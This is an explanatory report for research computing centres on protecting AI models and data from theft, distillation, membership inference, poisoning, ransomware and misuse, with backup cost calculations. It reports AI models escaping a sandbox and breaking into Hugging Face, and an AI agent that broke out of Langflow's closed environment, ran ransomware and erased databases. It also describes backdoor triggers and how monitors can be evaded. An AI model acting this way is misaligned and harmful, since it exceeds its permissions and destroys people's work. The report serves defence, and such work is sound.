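RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Which side is right probably depends on the machine. A server that only answers questions in text sends out very little data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A thousand users would receive 30 megabytes a day. If the centre capped the server at ten times that amount, a thief would need 15 months to extract 140 GB.

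However, Brown and colleagues also found that a thief could shrink weights 16-fold or more before sending them, then repair the damage with some further training. This would cut the 15 months to one. Their best-documented result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, though they saw signs that larger models compress even better. Slow links would therefore delay a thief less than the table suggests, and a model stolen from a centre might leave as a 9 GB file. The defence they prefer is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that survives copying and helps to trace a stolen model. Watermarking is cheap, but it only helps after the theft.

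### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends a hosted model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The attacker needs only an ordinary user account, not access to the weights. For language models, people usually call this method distillation, which is also a normal and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models.

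How closely a copy matches the original depends on the target model. In their review, Brown and colleagues cite work from 2016 that recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple model that turns a list of measurements into a probability. Each exact probability gives one equation in the model's weights, so 51 suitable answers can determine all 51 unknowns in a classifier with 50 measurements and one constant. Large language models are harder to copy exactly. Work from 2024 recovered the exact final layer of one, but no other layers. Brown and colleagues also report that copies trained on a language model's answers typically perform much worse than the original.

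In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies allegedly spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that none of them would see the whole campaign. That month Anthropic, the maker of Claude, made its own accusation against seven laboratories and described proxy networks and fake accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). These are claims by a rival government and a competitor, and the number of tokens taken does not measure how much the resulting models gained from them.

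A university's hosted model is in some ways easier to protect than Claude. Its users log in through their institutions, so it is harder for one person to get around a daily question limit by opening a thousand accounts. The service can also round its probabilities or leave them out, which removes the equations described above. Small specialised models, such as a classifier for one type of scan, need the most care because they have less to copy than a chatbot, and a few thousand questions may cover most of what they can do.

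### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It does not retrieve the record, which the attacker must already have or be able to guess, but the result can still harm someone. If a hospital trained a model only on people with HIV, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training set also learns that the person has HIV.

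Membership inference works because a model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that in the original version, the attacker trains several stand-in models, some with a given record and some without. The attacker compares their answers to learn what difference the record makes, then checks which group the real model resembles.

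Testing whether a single record was in the training data works poorly on the largest language models. They are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only a few times, so a single record leaves little trace. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), which uses only a model's answers, adds that the texts inside and outside the training set are often too alike to tell apart. Some researchers therefore test for whole datasets instead, combining many weak signals.

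Research groups are more likely to have a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model that they have trained further on a smaller collection of their own. Repeated training on a small collection leaves stronger traces of that collection in the model. In one comparison in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a leading method identified 30% of the texts used in training when it was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the texts that were not. When it was allowed to wrongly flag only 1%, it identified about 5%.

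The risk these figures imply depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. At the looser setting, the test flags 30 of the 100 members and 990 of the 9,900 others, so about 97% of the people it flags were never in the data. But if someone already thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular neighbour took part, a positive result raises that to 75%. A hospital therefore has reason to worry about the test being used on that neighbour, even though it is useless for finding members in a long list.

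Researchers do not agree on how to score these attacks. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for replacing the usual measures with broader benchmarks, so percentages like those above are best read as rough. Alnasir advises treating weights, checkpoints and logs as sensitive whenever the training data was, which makes sense whatever the exact percentages are. A group that follows this advice would not post a model trained on patient records just because it had kept the records private.

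### RAND's five security levels

Later work on protecting model weights has built on the framework in RAND's 2024 study. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as guessed passwords, unpatched software and forgotten copies. Others are more unusual, such as bribery, eavesdropping on the signals that hardware gives off, and armed break-ins. The study rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and assigned defences to the lowest level at which the attack became realistic. Each level includes the defences from the levels below it.

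| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, few and monitored copies, outside security tests, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted interfaces, an insider threat programme, elite test teams |
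| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | Encryption of weights even while in use, hardware limits on output, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough to protect against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

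An academic centre could plausibly reach SL1 everywhere and SL2 in a separate area for the few projects that need it. Even SL2 would be difficult for many centres, because it requires qualified security staff at all hours and keeps weights off researchers' own computers. SL3 is not realistic for a whole centre. RAND wrote for companies whose employees work on the company's own models, while a computing centre lets thousands of outsiders run their own programs beside other people's files. RAND also assumed that weights would take up terabytes, which makes a theft easier to notice, but most academic models are far smaller. SL2 was not designed to stop insiders, though a centre can add individual SL3 measures, such as the restricted interface, for a sensitive model.

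For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts where further effort would do the most good. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth. With this technology, the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on them, so even an administrator of the machine cannot read them. RAND's experts had strongly backed it two years earlier, when it was not yet ready for everyday use. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth.

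Neither of these hardware projects is among the paper's ten most cost-effective priorities, a list that accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. The list begins with a shared library of security tools and guidance, standards for expert attack tests, and ready-made plans for responding to incidents. A university can use all three without buying new machines. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits and so stands to gain from some of these recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

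### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. The distillation campaigns of 2026 collected models' answers rather than their weights. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). No weights are known to have been stolen in that breach, but it shows that a site holding many groups' models can be broken into.

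RAND points to one leak, or possibly two, that put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating publicly. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted one of the French company's models. Both copies came from people outside the developer whom it had chosen to trust, and universities normally share unpublished models with such people too.

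The absence of reported break-ins is only weakly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Universities also have far smaller security teams than companies with valuable weights do, so a theft from a university would be less likely to become known.

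## How could models and data be destroyed or altered, and can they be recovered?

Destroying a model is easier than stealing it, because nothing has to leave the centre. One mistyped command can erase a project's whole directory, and the largest loss in this section, at Kyoto University, involved no attacker. Alteration, like theft, can go unnoticed, because the files remain in place and still load.

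### Who can delete a model

Supercomputers run Linux, where permission to delete a file normally depends on the directory that contains it. Anyone who can write to the directory can delete the files in it, including a colleague's files and files marked read-only.

Large models usually end up in a shared directory because they don't fit anywhere else. On RIKYU, the AI machine in Kobe, a user's private home area holds 50 GB, enough for about a third of the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. The group area starts at 1 TB, and RIKEN lets every group member read and write there. A full checkpoint of the same model is 980 GB, so a group that keeps the default terabyte has to delete one checkpoint before it can save the next. A crash between the two steps would leave the group without a checkpoint. People who delete huge files every day will also eventually delete the wrong one.

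Under a community account, one gateway user who finds a way to run their own commands may be able to erase everybody's results. A project with its own accounts can at least move finished models into a directory that only one or two people can write to.

The centre also deletes files when it clears scratch storage. Finished work is most at risk when files are deleted by age, because nobody modifies the weights of a completed model or the dataset behind it. Centres often do not back up this storage either. According to *Data Archiving*, a guide to the Korean supercomputer Nurion, administrators regularly back up home directories, but users must copy anything else to the tape archive themselves. JAIST, a Japanese graduate university, offers research projects about 10 TB of fast shared storage and labels it "No Backup".

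Checkpoints protect a run against a crash, but they count as backups only if copies are also kept somewhere else, which some groups overlook. One mistyped command, stolen account or storage failure can destroy a hundred checkpoints if they are all in the same directory.

### Kyoto University, December 2021

Between 14 and 16 December 2021, a faulty backup program ran for 43 hours on Kyoto University's supercomputer and deleted about 77 TB of files from a volume called /LARGE0. The university's *Data loss in storage* (2021) first put the loss at nearly 100 TB, then corrected it to 77 TB, in roughly 34 million files belonging to 14 groups. Backups could not restore the files of four of those groups. The university did not publish how much data the other ten recovered.

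The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), took full responsibility in a letter that The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes in translation. The backup script contained a command that deleted log files more than ten days old. HPE revised the script and renamed a variable that this command used, to make the script more readable. It then overwrote the old version with the new one while the old one was still running.

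The program that runs such scripts reads them piece by piece while running them. It had started on the old script and continued with the new one, which used a variable that the old one had never set. Without a log directory to work on, the command deleted old files in /LARGE0 instead. Testing the new script beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem, because it failed only when HPE replaced the old script during a run.

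According to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*, /LARGE0 held the originals, and the backups were on another volume, /LARGE1. The Stack describes /LARGE0 as backup storage, which understates the loss.

The program did not delete anything users had changed since 3 December. A team in the middle of a training run would have kept its newest checkpoints but lost the dataset it was training on.

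Kyoto's backup was a mirror. The system periodically made /LARGE1 match /LARGE0, so a file missing from /LARGE0 was also removed from /LARGE1 at the next update. Mirroring therefore protects well against disk failure but poorly against mistakes. The university has not explained why four groups had no usable backup. The deletion may already have been mirrored, or the groups may never have had a backup, since Kyoto University's *Use of Storage* describes /LARGE1 as the backup area only "by default" and groups can change their backup settings.

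Backups resumed on 31 January 2022, after more than six weeks without any. The new version keeps deleted files for about a week. That would have been enough in December, when staff noticed the problem within two days, but a group that discovered a deletion only after a two-week holiday could still lose its files. The university also told users that they might need to copy important files to another system.

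### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand money for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security company Sysdig, describes an attack, reported in July, that an AI agent carried out largely by itself. Sysdig considers it the first known case of ransomware run by an agent from start to finish.

The agent got in through Langflow, a free program for building applications around language models. An old flaw in Langflow lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it without logging in. The agent collected passwords and keys there, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration records of one service, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then erased whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have brought the records back.

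There is good evidence that an AI was involved in the attack. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later, and its code was full of comments explaining its choice of targets. It is less certain that the AI ran the attack from beginning to end, because the agent entered the database with an administrator's password whose origin Sysdig could not establish, and a person may have supplied it. The model may also have invented the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, since the address is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, although it also belongs to a working wallet.

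Sysdig did not name the victim. The databases held customer records, and nothing in the report suggests that the victim was a university or computing centre. But research centres use the same software. RIKEN, for example, included Langflow in its list of programs for RIKYU. RIKYU was not necessarily vulnerable, because Langflow's developers have fixed the flaw and an attacker would also have to reach the server.

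*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported on 20 July that the same attacker had soon returned with ransomware aimed at AI work. It searches for about 180 types of file, including the usual formats for weights, checkpoints and training data. It encrypts only parts of each file, which is much faster and still makes a large checkpoint useless. The agent needed less than five and a half minutes to develop a way out of Langflow's closed-off environment and onto the machine's own disks. The ransomware cannot send files anywhere, so the only threat is destruction.

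Clark puts the cost of rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model at $75,000 to $500,000, an estimate from a firm that sells protection against such attacks. Model weights are ordinary files, so a group with an intact backup can restore them exactly. Clark's statement that encrypted models cannot be restored is true only for groups without one. He recommends keeping snapshots offline or in a form nobody can change. He names no organisation that has lost a model to this tool, and his references to text "planted" for the agent suggest that the Langflow server may have been a decoy.

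### Changes that leave the files in place

A model can have 70 billion weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them that some are wrong. Random damage often makes the model's answers nonsensical, but a deliberate change can be harder to notice. Someone with write access could train the model a little further so that it answers only one kind of question wrongly, then save the result under the old name. The usual test scores might hardly change. If the altered file is a checkpoint from the middle of a training run and training resumes from it, later checkpoints can inherit the change.

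Poisoned training data can produce a similar result without any access to the model. If an attacker adds scans of diseased lungs to a hospital's collection, each with a small mark in one corner and the label "healthy", a model trained on them may learn that the mark means healthy. When the data comes from the public internet, the attacker may not have to break in, because anyone who takes over an abandoned web address listed in a collection such as Coyo controls what the next research group downloads from it.

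Opening a model file can also run malicious code. Many Python programs save models in the pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can include running other code, so loading an untrusted pickle file is in effect running a stranger's program. On a supercomputer, that program can read the user's SSH keys and erase the whole group's directory.

Schuppli and colleagues list poisoned models that exploit pickle as a threat to AI work on Alps, citing a press report about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. They also warn of dependency confusion, in which an installation program fetches a malicious public package because it has the same name as a private one. They consider AI projects attractive targets because they run on powerful, well-connected machines.

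### What the checks catch

The best remedy for pickle is a format that holds only data. Safetensors, which Clark calls the current standard for saving weights safely, stores a description of each block of numbers followed by the numbers themselves, with no code to run. However, many models come with their own Python code, and a user who runs it is as exposed as with pickle.

A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different string. If a group had stored its model's checksum somewhere else, it could recalculate the checksum and check whether the file had changed after a break-in like the one at Fugaku, where the intruders held an administrator's key. Reading a 140 GB file at one gigabyte a second takes under two and a half minutes. A list of checksums for a dataset would also show which images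 had changed since the group first downloaded them.

If the checksum is in the same directory as the model, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the checksum with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
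|---|---|---|
| Data-only format | Code hidden in the weights file | Altered weights; malicious code supplied alongside the model |
| Checksum | Any change since someone calculated it | Earlier changes; an intruder who replaces the checksum as well |
| Signature | Altered files, even with a new checksum | A stolen signing key; a poisoned model that its developer signed in good faith; an old version passed off as the latest |
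| Test questions with known answers | Damage that affects those questions | Changes that only a particular input sets off |

Checksums and signatures are least useful during training, when the weights are supposed to change at every step. An intruder who controls the training program can have it save altered checkpoints with valid checksums. Until training ends, a group relies on controlling who can write to the checkpoint directory and on a record of which job saved each file.

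CSCS, the Swiss centre that runs Alps, uses other safeguards besides file checks. Schuppli and colleagues recommend teaching users about the risks of running unverified code or models, especially those from untrusted or obscure sources. They also encourage users to get software from registries that scan it for known weaknesses. A firewall monitors outgoing traffic, and staff can cut off a suspicious source and investigate.

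This is reasonable advice for a centre that can't inspect everything its users download, but it leaves gaps. A scan for known weaknesses won't reveal a model that someone has trained to misbehave. Watching the network may expose a malicious file that contacts its author, but not one that only deletes a directory. A cautious group can first open an unfamiliar model under an account with no keys, no network access and no permission to write to the project's files.

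### Getting the work back

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment. It takes up little space at first because the system only keeps old versions of files that later change. Someone who deletes a directory by mistake can often restore it within minutes. UTech, a university research computing service, uses snapshots to cover accidental deletion for a set number of days, but its standard terms exclude a catastrophic failure of the main storage. Snapshots are usually stored on the same disks as the files they protect. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete both, and the ransomware that Clark analysed contains code for erasing the restore copies that Windows keeps.

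The most valuable copy is therefore one that the user's account cannot erase. A backup server can make such a copy by fetching the files itself, provided it has permission to read the project's directory and nobody on the supercomputer has a login for the server. Some storage systems can also block changes to a file, or its deletion, until a set date. A tape on a shelf offers much the same protection.

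Keeping backups on a different server is not enough if that server is badly protected. In the first attack that Sysdig described, the agent found a storage service holding backups and AI models and got in with the manufacturer's default password.

At least one copy should be kept at another site, in case a fire or an intruder reaches everything at the first. Kyushu University offers its faculty a data service with regular remote backups and a limit of 2 TB per person. That is enough for a finished 70-billion-parameter model and one full checkpoint, but not for all the checkpoints saved during a long training run. If a group encrypts its remote copies to protect them from theft, it must also keep the key off the supercomputer. Otherwise ransomware could destroy both the originals and the key needed to read the backups.

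How long to keep old copies depends on how long damage can go unnoticed. People notice a deleted directory within days, but they might use an altered model for months before noticing the change. By then, a backup that goes back one week contains only altered versions. A group could keep daily copies for two weeks, weekly copies for several months, and the finished weights, code and dataset permanently.

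A group can't be sure a backup works until someone has restored it. To test this, they can copy a checkpoint from the backup into an empty directory, compare its checksum and resume training for a few hundred steps. If the model's error continues from where the original run left it, the checkpoint is probably complete. The test can reveal a file that the backup copied while the training program was still writing it, or a copy that has the weights but lacks the optimiser's averages.

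The test also shows how long recovery takes. Even at a full 10 gigabits a second, copying back the 77 TB that Kyoto lost would take 17 hours.

### What an extra copy costs

RIKYU's price list makes it possible to compare the cost of backups with the cost of lost work. RIKEN's *理化学研究所の計算資源利用について*, a notice to applicants for research funding, sets the price at 300 yen per GPU hour before tax. 日本時事新聞 gave the same figure for outside users in November 2026. Suppose a group trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 of the machine's 1,600 GPUs for 30 days:

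512 × 24 × 30 = 368,640 GPU hours

368,640 × 300 yen = 110.6 million yen.

On the last day, someone erases the project's directory. What the group loses depends on the age of its last intact copy elsewhere.

| Age of the last copy | GPU hours lost | Cost of repeating them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 512 | 0.15 million yen |
| 1 day | 12,288 | 3.7 million yen |
| 5 days | 61,440 | 18.4 million yen |
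| No copy | 368,640 | 110.6 million yen |

RIKEN's notice does not yet give a price for shared storage, so this comparison uses Kyushu University's. Its *Usage Fee System* (2026) lists 100 TB of large-capacity storage at 13,000 yen a month for academic users. That would hold about a hundred full checkpoints of this model and costs as much as five minutes of the training run. Each daily copy of a checkpoint would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

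With daily copies instead of a five-day-old one, the group would lose at most one day's work and save at least 14.7 million yen. The storage is worth buying if the chance of such a loss during the month is greater than

13,000 ÷ 14.7 million, or about 1 in 1,100.

Few groups could honestly put their risk lower than that when any member can delete the directory by accident.

Kyushu's price is for users of its supercomputer, who must also sign up for computing time. A group that needs storage elsewhere might pay far more. At a hundred times the rate, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 11, and keeping a hundred checkpoints would be hard to justify. Keeping only the latest ten would cut the bill by 90% and still limit the loss to a day, but the group could then go back only ten days if it discovered an altered file. These sums also exclude the hours needed to set up and test the copies.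 At centres that back up only home directories, researchers must do this work themselves.

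## How are research computers and hosted models misused, and how would a centre notice?

Someone can misuse a supercomputer without stealing or damaging any files. Outsiders may break in to use the processors, and authorised users may run work that their project's grant does not cover. People with access to a hosted model may also use it for harm, such as writing fraudulent emails. A break-in may show up in the login records, and work outside the grant may show up in the accounting records. A harmful request to a hosted model is harder to spot because it uses the same program and processors as a harmless one.

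### Outsiders taking computing time

Intruders may have been mining cryptocurrency on research machines well before the European break-ins of 2020. American prosecutors accuse two Canadians, Ryan James Roach and Mathiew James Stubbings, of doing so at universities in the United States between June 2016 and December 2019. Canada extradited Roach on 28 October 2026, and he appeared in a federal court in New York state on 3 November. Neither man has been convicted.

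*Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) describes an indictment covering at least four universities in New York, Tennessee, North Carolina and Massachusetts. Prosecutors allege that the accused men looked for universities whose supercomputers had exploitable weaknesses and rented servers in Europe and the United States under false names. They allegedly used those servers to break in, steal login credentials and install cryptocurrency mining software and rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. *Canadian extradited to US for allegedly hacking schools* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors also allege the men used one victim's computers to disguise where their attacks on others came from.

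Ten computers were allegedly mining at the peak. Whether these were whole machines or single nodes of larger ones is unclear, but the indictment describes at least one supercomputer that lost much of its processing power to the mining. MacLean (2026), in *A Saskatoon man is being held in a U.S. jail awaiting trial*, reports that repairs to one supercomputer cost an estimated $300,000 or more. That figure, from the Canadian judge who approved the extradition, excludes the research the machine could not do in the meantime. Officials have not disclosed how much the men allegedly earned from Electroneum, the obscure cryptocurrency they are accused of mining.

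Roach denies taking part. Investigators found that he had searched Google for security weaknesses in the target computers. He says that Stubbings, a business partner, had access to the servers involved, and that he was searching to find out what Stubbings was doing. He points out that he began looking into high-performance computing at one of the universities only after the attack had started. The judge thought Stubbings appeared to be the main actor. However, a Canadian extradition judge decides only whether the evidence justifies a trial, so a jury may still accept Roach's explanation. Stubbings is fighting extradition in Ontario. The charges carry up to ten years in prison.

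A grand jury indicted the men in April 2022, more than two years after the mining allegedly stopped, and Roach appeared in an American court four years after that. Prosecution is far too slow to limit the damage, so a centre has to notice the theft while it is happening.

A patient thief could take a lot without attracting attention. Suppose an intruder used 1% of RIKYU's 1,600 GPUs for a year:

16 GPUs × 24 × 365 = 140,160 GPU hours

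140,160 × 300 yen = 42 million yen.

Other users would hardly notice the longer queue, but the stolen computing time would be enough for more than a third of the month-long training run priced earlier.

### What centres forbid their own users

Misuse by authorised users is often less dramatic than a break-in. A doctoral student might train a model for her start-up, or a group with computing hours left at the end of the year might let friends use them. These users are allowed on the computer, so whether this counts as misuse depends on the terms they agreed to.

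ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) prohibits using the American research network's machines for financial gain or any unlawful purpose, and limits each project to work that fits the goals in its approved application. Users agree to the policy when they first register and again every 12 months. The student's start-up breaks both rules, and the borrowed hours break the second. ACCESS awards computing time for teaching and for open research intended for publication, so using it for anything else takes hours that other applicants could have used.

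Other rules make these enforceable. Each person may have only one ACCESS identity and may not share it, because usage records are of little use when several people share a login. The head of each project must vet its members and remove those who leave. Anyone who breaks the policy may lose the use of ACCESS and the centres' machines, and ACCESS reports illegal activity to the authorities.

Some bans cover work that could be legitimate research. CSCS does not allow web crawling on Alps. Crawling means using a program to download many web pages, usually to build a dataset. Users can reach the internet from the machine, but they may not download in bulk from websites that have not agreed to it.

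Schuppli and colleagues describe how crawlers for AI projects can cause problems for both websites and the computing centre. Crawlers increase the bills of the websites they visit, whose owners often feel that they get little in return, and some owners now set traps to slow crawlers down. Alps, the CSCS machine, reaches the internet through a limited set of public IP addresses. If an outside company blacklists them because of one user's crawler, everyone else on the machine may lose access to that company's services. Downloading from a list of old web addresses can have the same effect if some of them now lead to malware.

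CSCS generally tries to stay neutral about what its users do and leaves ethical questions to other institutions and to peer review. Schuppli and colleagues concede that it cannot stay fully neutral when the safety of the machine is at stake. They mention attempts to use its infrastructure to run a captcha cracker, a program that defeats the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. They do not say who was responsible or how CSCS found out.

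### Harmful requests to a hosted model

A user could ask a hosted model for help with malware, fraud or dangerous work in biology. ACCESS's policy has no separate rule about what people may ask a model, so its general ban on unlawful purposes has to cover such cases.

A centre can see more of how a model is used when it runs the model itself. If it offers the model as a service, the gateway can record each question with the user's name and the time, and a filter can check questions and answers for signs of misuse. If a user downloads a public model and runs it as an ordinary job, the scheduler records only the resources used, such as four GPUs for an hour, and the questions may never leave the program's memory. Restricting a hosted model to approved groups therefore helps only if users can't download the same model themselves.

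Reading the questions does not always show whether someone is misusing a model either, because a malware researcher may ask exactly what a criminal would. The rule that work must fit the approved project helps, because questions about evading antivirus software make sense from a computer security group but need explaining if they come from a project on river sediment.

### Tracing jobs to people

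To notice that someone has used too much, a centre has to know who used what. This is simple when everyone has their own account, because the scheduler records the owner, size and length of every job. Under a community account, it records the gateway as the owner instead of the individual user.

Suppose a gateway with 2,000 users normally consumes 40,000 GPU hours a month, and one month the total rises to 50,000. If the gateway attaches a user identifier to each job, staff can check whether many people were busy before a conference or whether 9,000 of the extra 10,000 hours belong to one person who had never used more than 50.

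XSEDE, the American network that followed TeraGrid and preceded ACCESS, asked its gateways for much the same registers, identifiers and usage figures as TeraGrid had, according to Indiana University's *Security and accounting requirements and recommendations for XSEDE Science Gateways*, an archived page from 2018. XSEDE also asked gateways to keep a log and to be able to restrict job submissions for individual users, which lets a gateway stop a suspicious user itself.

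An identifier links jobs only to a login, which may have been stolen. Staff can check by asking the login's owner whether the jobs are theirs.

Limits on job submission reduce the damage done before anyone notices misuse. Suppose a gateway allows each user 200 GPU hours a day, and a thief uses a stolen login for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. The thief can use at most 800 GPU hours over the four calendar days, worth 240,000 yen at RIKYU's price. Without a limit, a thief who used 512 GPUs for those 60 hours would take 9.2 million yen's worth.

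Training on 512 GPUs would exceed a 200 GPU-hour limit in under 25 minutes, so anyone training a large model needs an exemption. The exempt accounts then become the ones most worth stealing. A centre can make each exemption expire when the training run ends and monitor exempt accounts more closely.

### What logins, network traffic and power use reveal

An intruder has to log in or break in before starting a job. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, lists preventing misuse among its security goals and runs a modified SSH server that helps detect intrusions. A login from a new country at an odd hour is weak evidence of an intrusion because researchers travel, but it becomes more suspicious if the account then submits a type of job it has never run before.

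Staff can next check network logs for signs of cryptocurrency mining. Most miners join a pool, which divides up the work and shares the payments. The mining program has to contact the pool's server regularly, and few scientific programs need to do that from a compute node. Staff can compare the destinations of outgoing traffic with lists of known pools.

CSCS continuously monitors the volume of internet traffic, which can reveal violations of its ban on crawling because crawlers download a lot of data. A miner exchanges so little data that a rule based on volume would miss it. A rule based on destinations can also fail if the intruder routes the traffic through another hacked computer at a respectable university, much as prosecutors say Roach and Stubbings did to hide their identities.

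A miner can disguise the destination of its traffic more easily than the work it does. Programs differ in how they use a machine, and a centre can measure this without reading anyone's files:

1. Sensors record each node's power use, processor activity, memory traffic and communication with other nodes every few seconds.
2. Software matches the readings to the job that was running and reduces them to a profile, such as the average load, how much it varies and how often the job writes to disk.
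3. Staff label a collection of past jobs by type, and a program called a classifier learns which profiles go with which type.
4. The classifier compares each new job with the types it knows. It raises an alarm if the job resembles mining, or if it looks nothing like what the user's project is supposed to run.

A large training run has a recognisable pattern of activity. Its GPUs exchange data at every step, and Schuppli and colleagues observed on Alps that saving checkpoints can cause regular, temporary drops in training speed. Cryptocurrency mining, by contrast, tends to produce a steady load with almost no communication between nodes.

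The most common measurement, GPU utilisation, is the share of time in which a GPU was doing anything at all. Schuppli and colleagues warn that it can stay high and constant while the actual load changes, so mining and training could look identical by this measure. Their tool records finer details, such as how busy the chip's AI arithmetic units are and how much data passes through memory. It also helps with the second step by sorting the readings by job, which the Nvidia software that supplies them does not do.

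CSCS built this tool to help users find out why their programs run slowly. Schuppli and colleagues do not test whether it can catch misuse, so their work shows that a centre can collect the readings but not how accurately a classifier could identify misuse from them. A centre would have to measure that accuracy on its own jobs. It would have few real cases of misuse to learn from, and new research methods would keep producing profiles that were not in the classifier's training data.

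Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of program. Training a model for a start-up looks the same as training one for a thesis, and a model server uses similar amounts of power whether it is explaining photosynthesis or writing malware. Profiles are therefore best suited to catching cryptocurrency miners.

### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Misuse is rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose 1 job in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 jobs, it will flag

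1 × 0.99 = 0.99 bad jobs

9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99 good jobs.

That is about a hundred false alarms for each true one, so a flagged job has a 1% chance of being bad. The detector classifies 99% of all jobs correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of them correctly.

The rate of false alarms matters far more than the share of bad jobs caught. The table applies the same example to a centre that runs 5,000 jobs a day, where staff need 15 minutes to check each alarm.

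| Good jobs wrongly flagged | Alarms per day | Chance that an alarm is real | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1% | 12.6 hours |
| 0.1% | 5.5 | 9% | 1.4 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 15 minutes |

A centre can reduce false alarms by combining two kinds of evidence. Suppose staff look only at flagged jobs that also contact an unfamiliar outside server, and that this second test catches 90% of bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about one false alarm per 10,000 jobs remains, and nearly half of the alarms are real. However, the centre now catches 89% of bad jobs instead of 99%.

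Counting alarms by user rather than by job also helps. A miner needs to run for weeks to make money, so one missed job matters little if the next thirty from the same account set off the detector. An unusual but legitimate program may also set it off every time, but once staff have checked the program, they can record its profile as harmless for that project.

### Do centres have the data and staff to watch their users?

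Ian Lee's June 2026 opinion article, *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, discusses a US Department of Energy programme that connects national laboratories' supercomputers to commercial clouds, industry partners and many more researchers. Lee argues that supercomputing centres have underinvested in behavioural monitoring, which means learning how each user normally behaves and looking for departures from it. He thinks most lack the systems to collect the necessary logs, baselines of normal behaviour and analysts to investigate what looks abnormal.

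Lee traces the gap to a time when federal supercomputers served a small group of vetted researchers and often had no connection to outside networks. Their operators resisted any security measure that slowed down the calculations, which made sense while staff knew who was using the machines. Lee wants the laboratories to build up monitoring as they open their machines to more people.

He is a director at ShorePoint, a cybersecurity company, and firms like his stand to gain if the government spends more on monitoring. The article also gives no figures and names no centre where monitoring failed. Its account of the past fits national laboratories better than university centres, which have served many outside users for decades. CSCS is at least a partial exception on logs, since it already gathers detailed readings from across Alps.

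Lee's point about analysts is more convincing. Schuppli and colleagues, who don't sell a monitoring service, write that publicly funded centres have tighter resources than leading commercial ones. Checking 50 alarms a day would occupy more than one full-time employee, and staff might stop looking carefully after a few weeks of almost nothing but false alarms. Collecting more logs without hiring anyone to read them could leave a centre worse off than simply limiting each user's hours.

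Baselines are also harder to establish in research than in an office. An accountant does much the same work every month, but a scientist may run nothing for half a year and then use her whole allocation in the two weeks before a deadline. A sudden peak in use can therefore come from an honest researcher as well as a thief.

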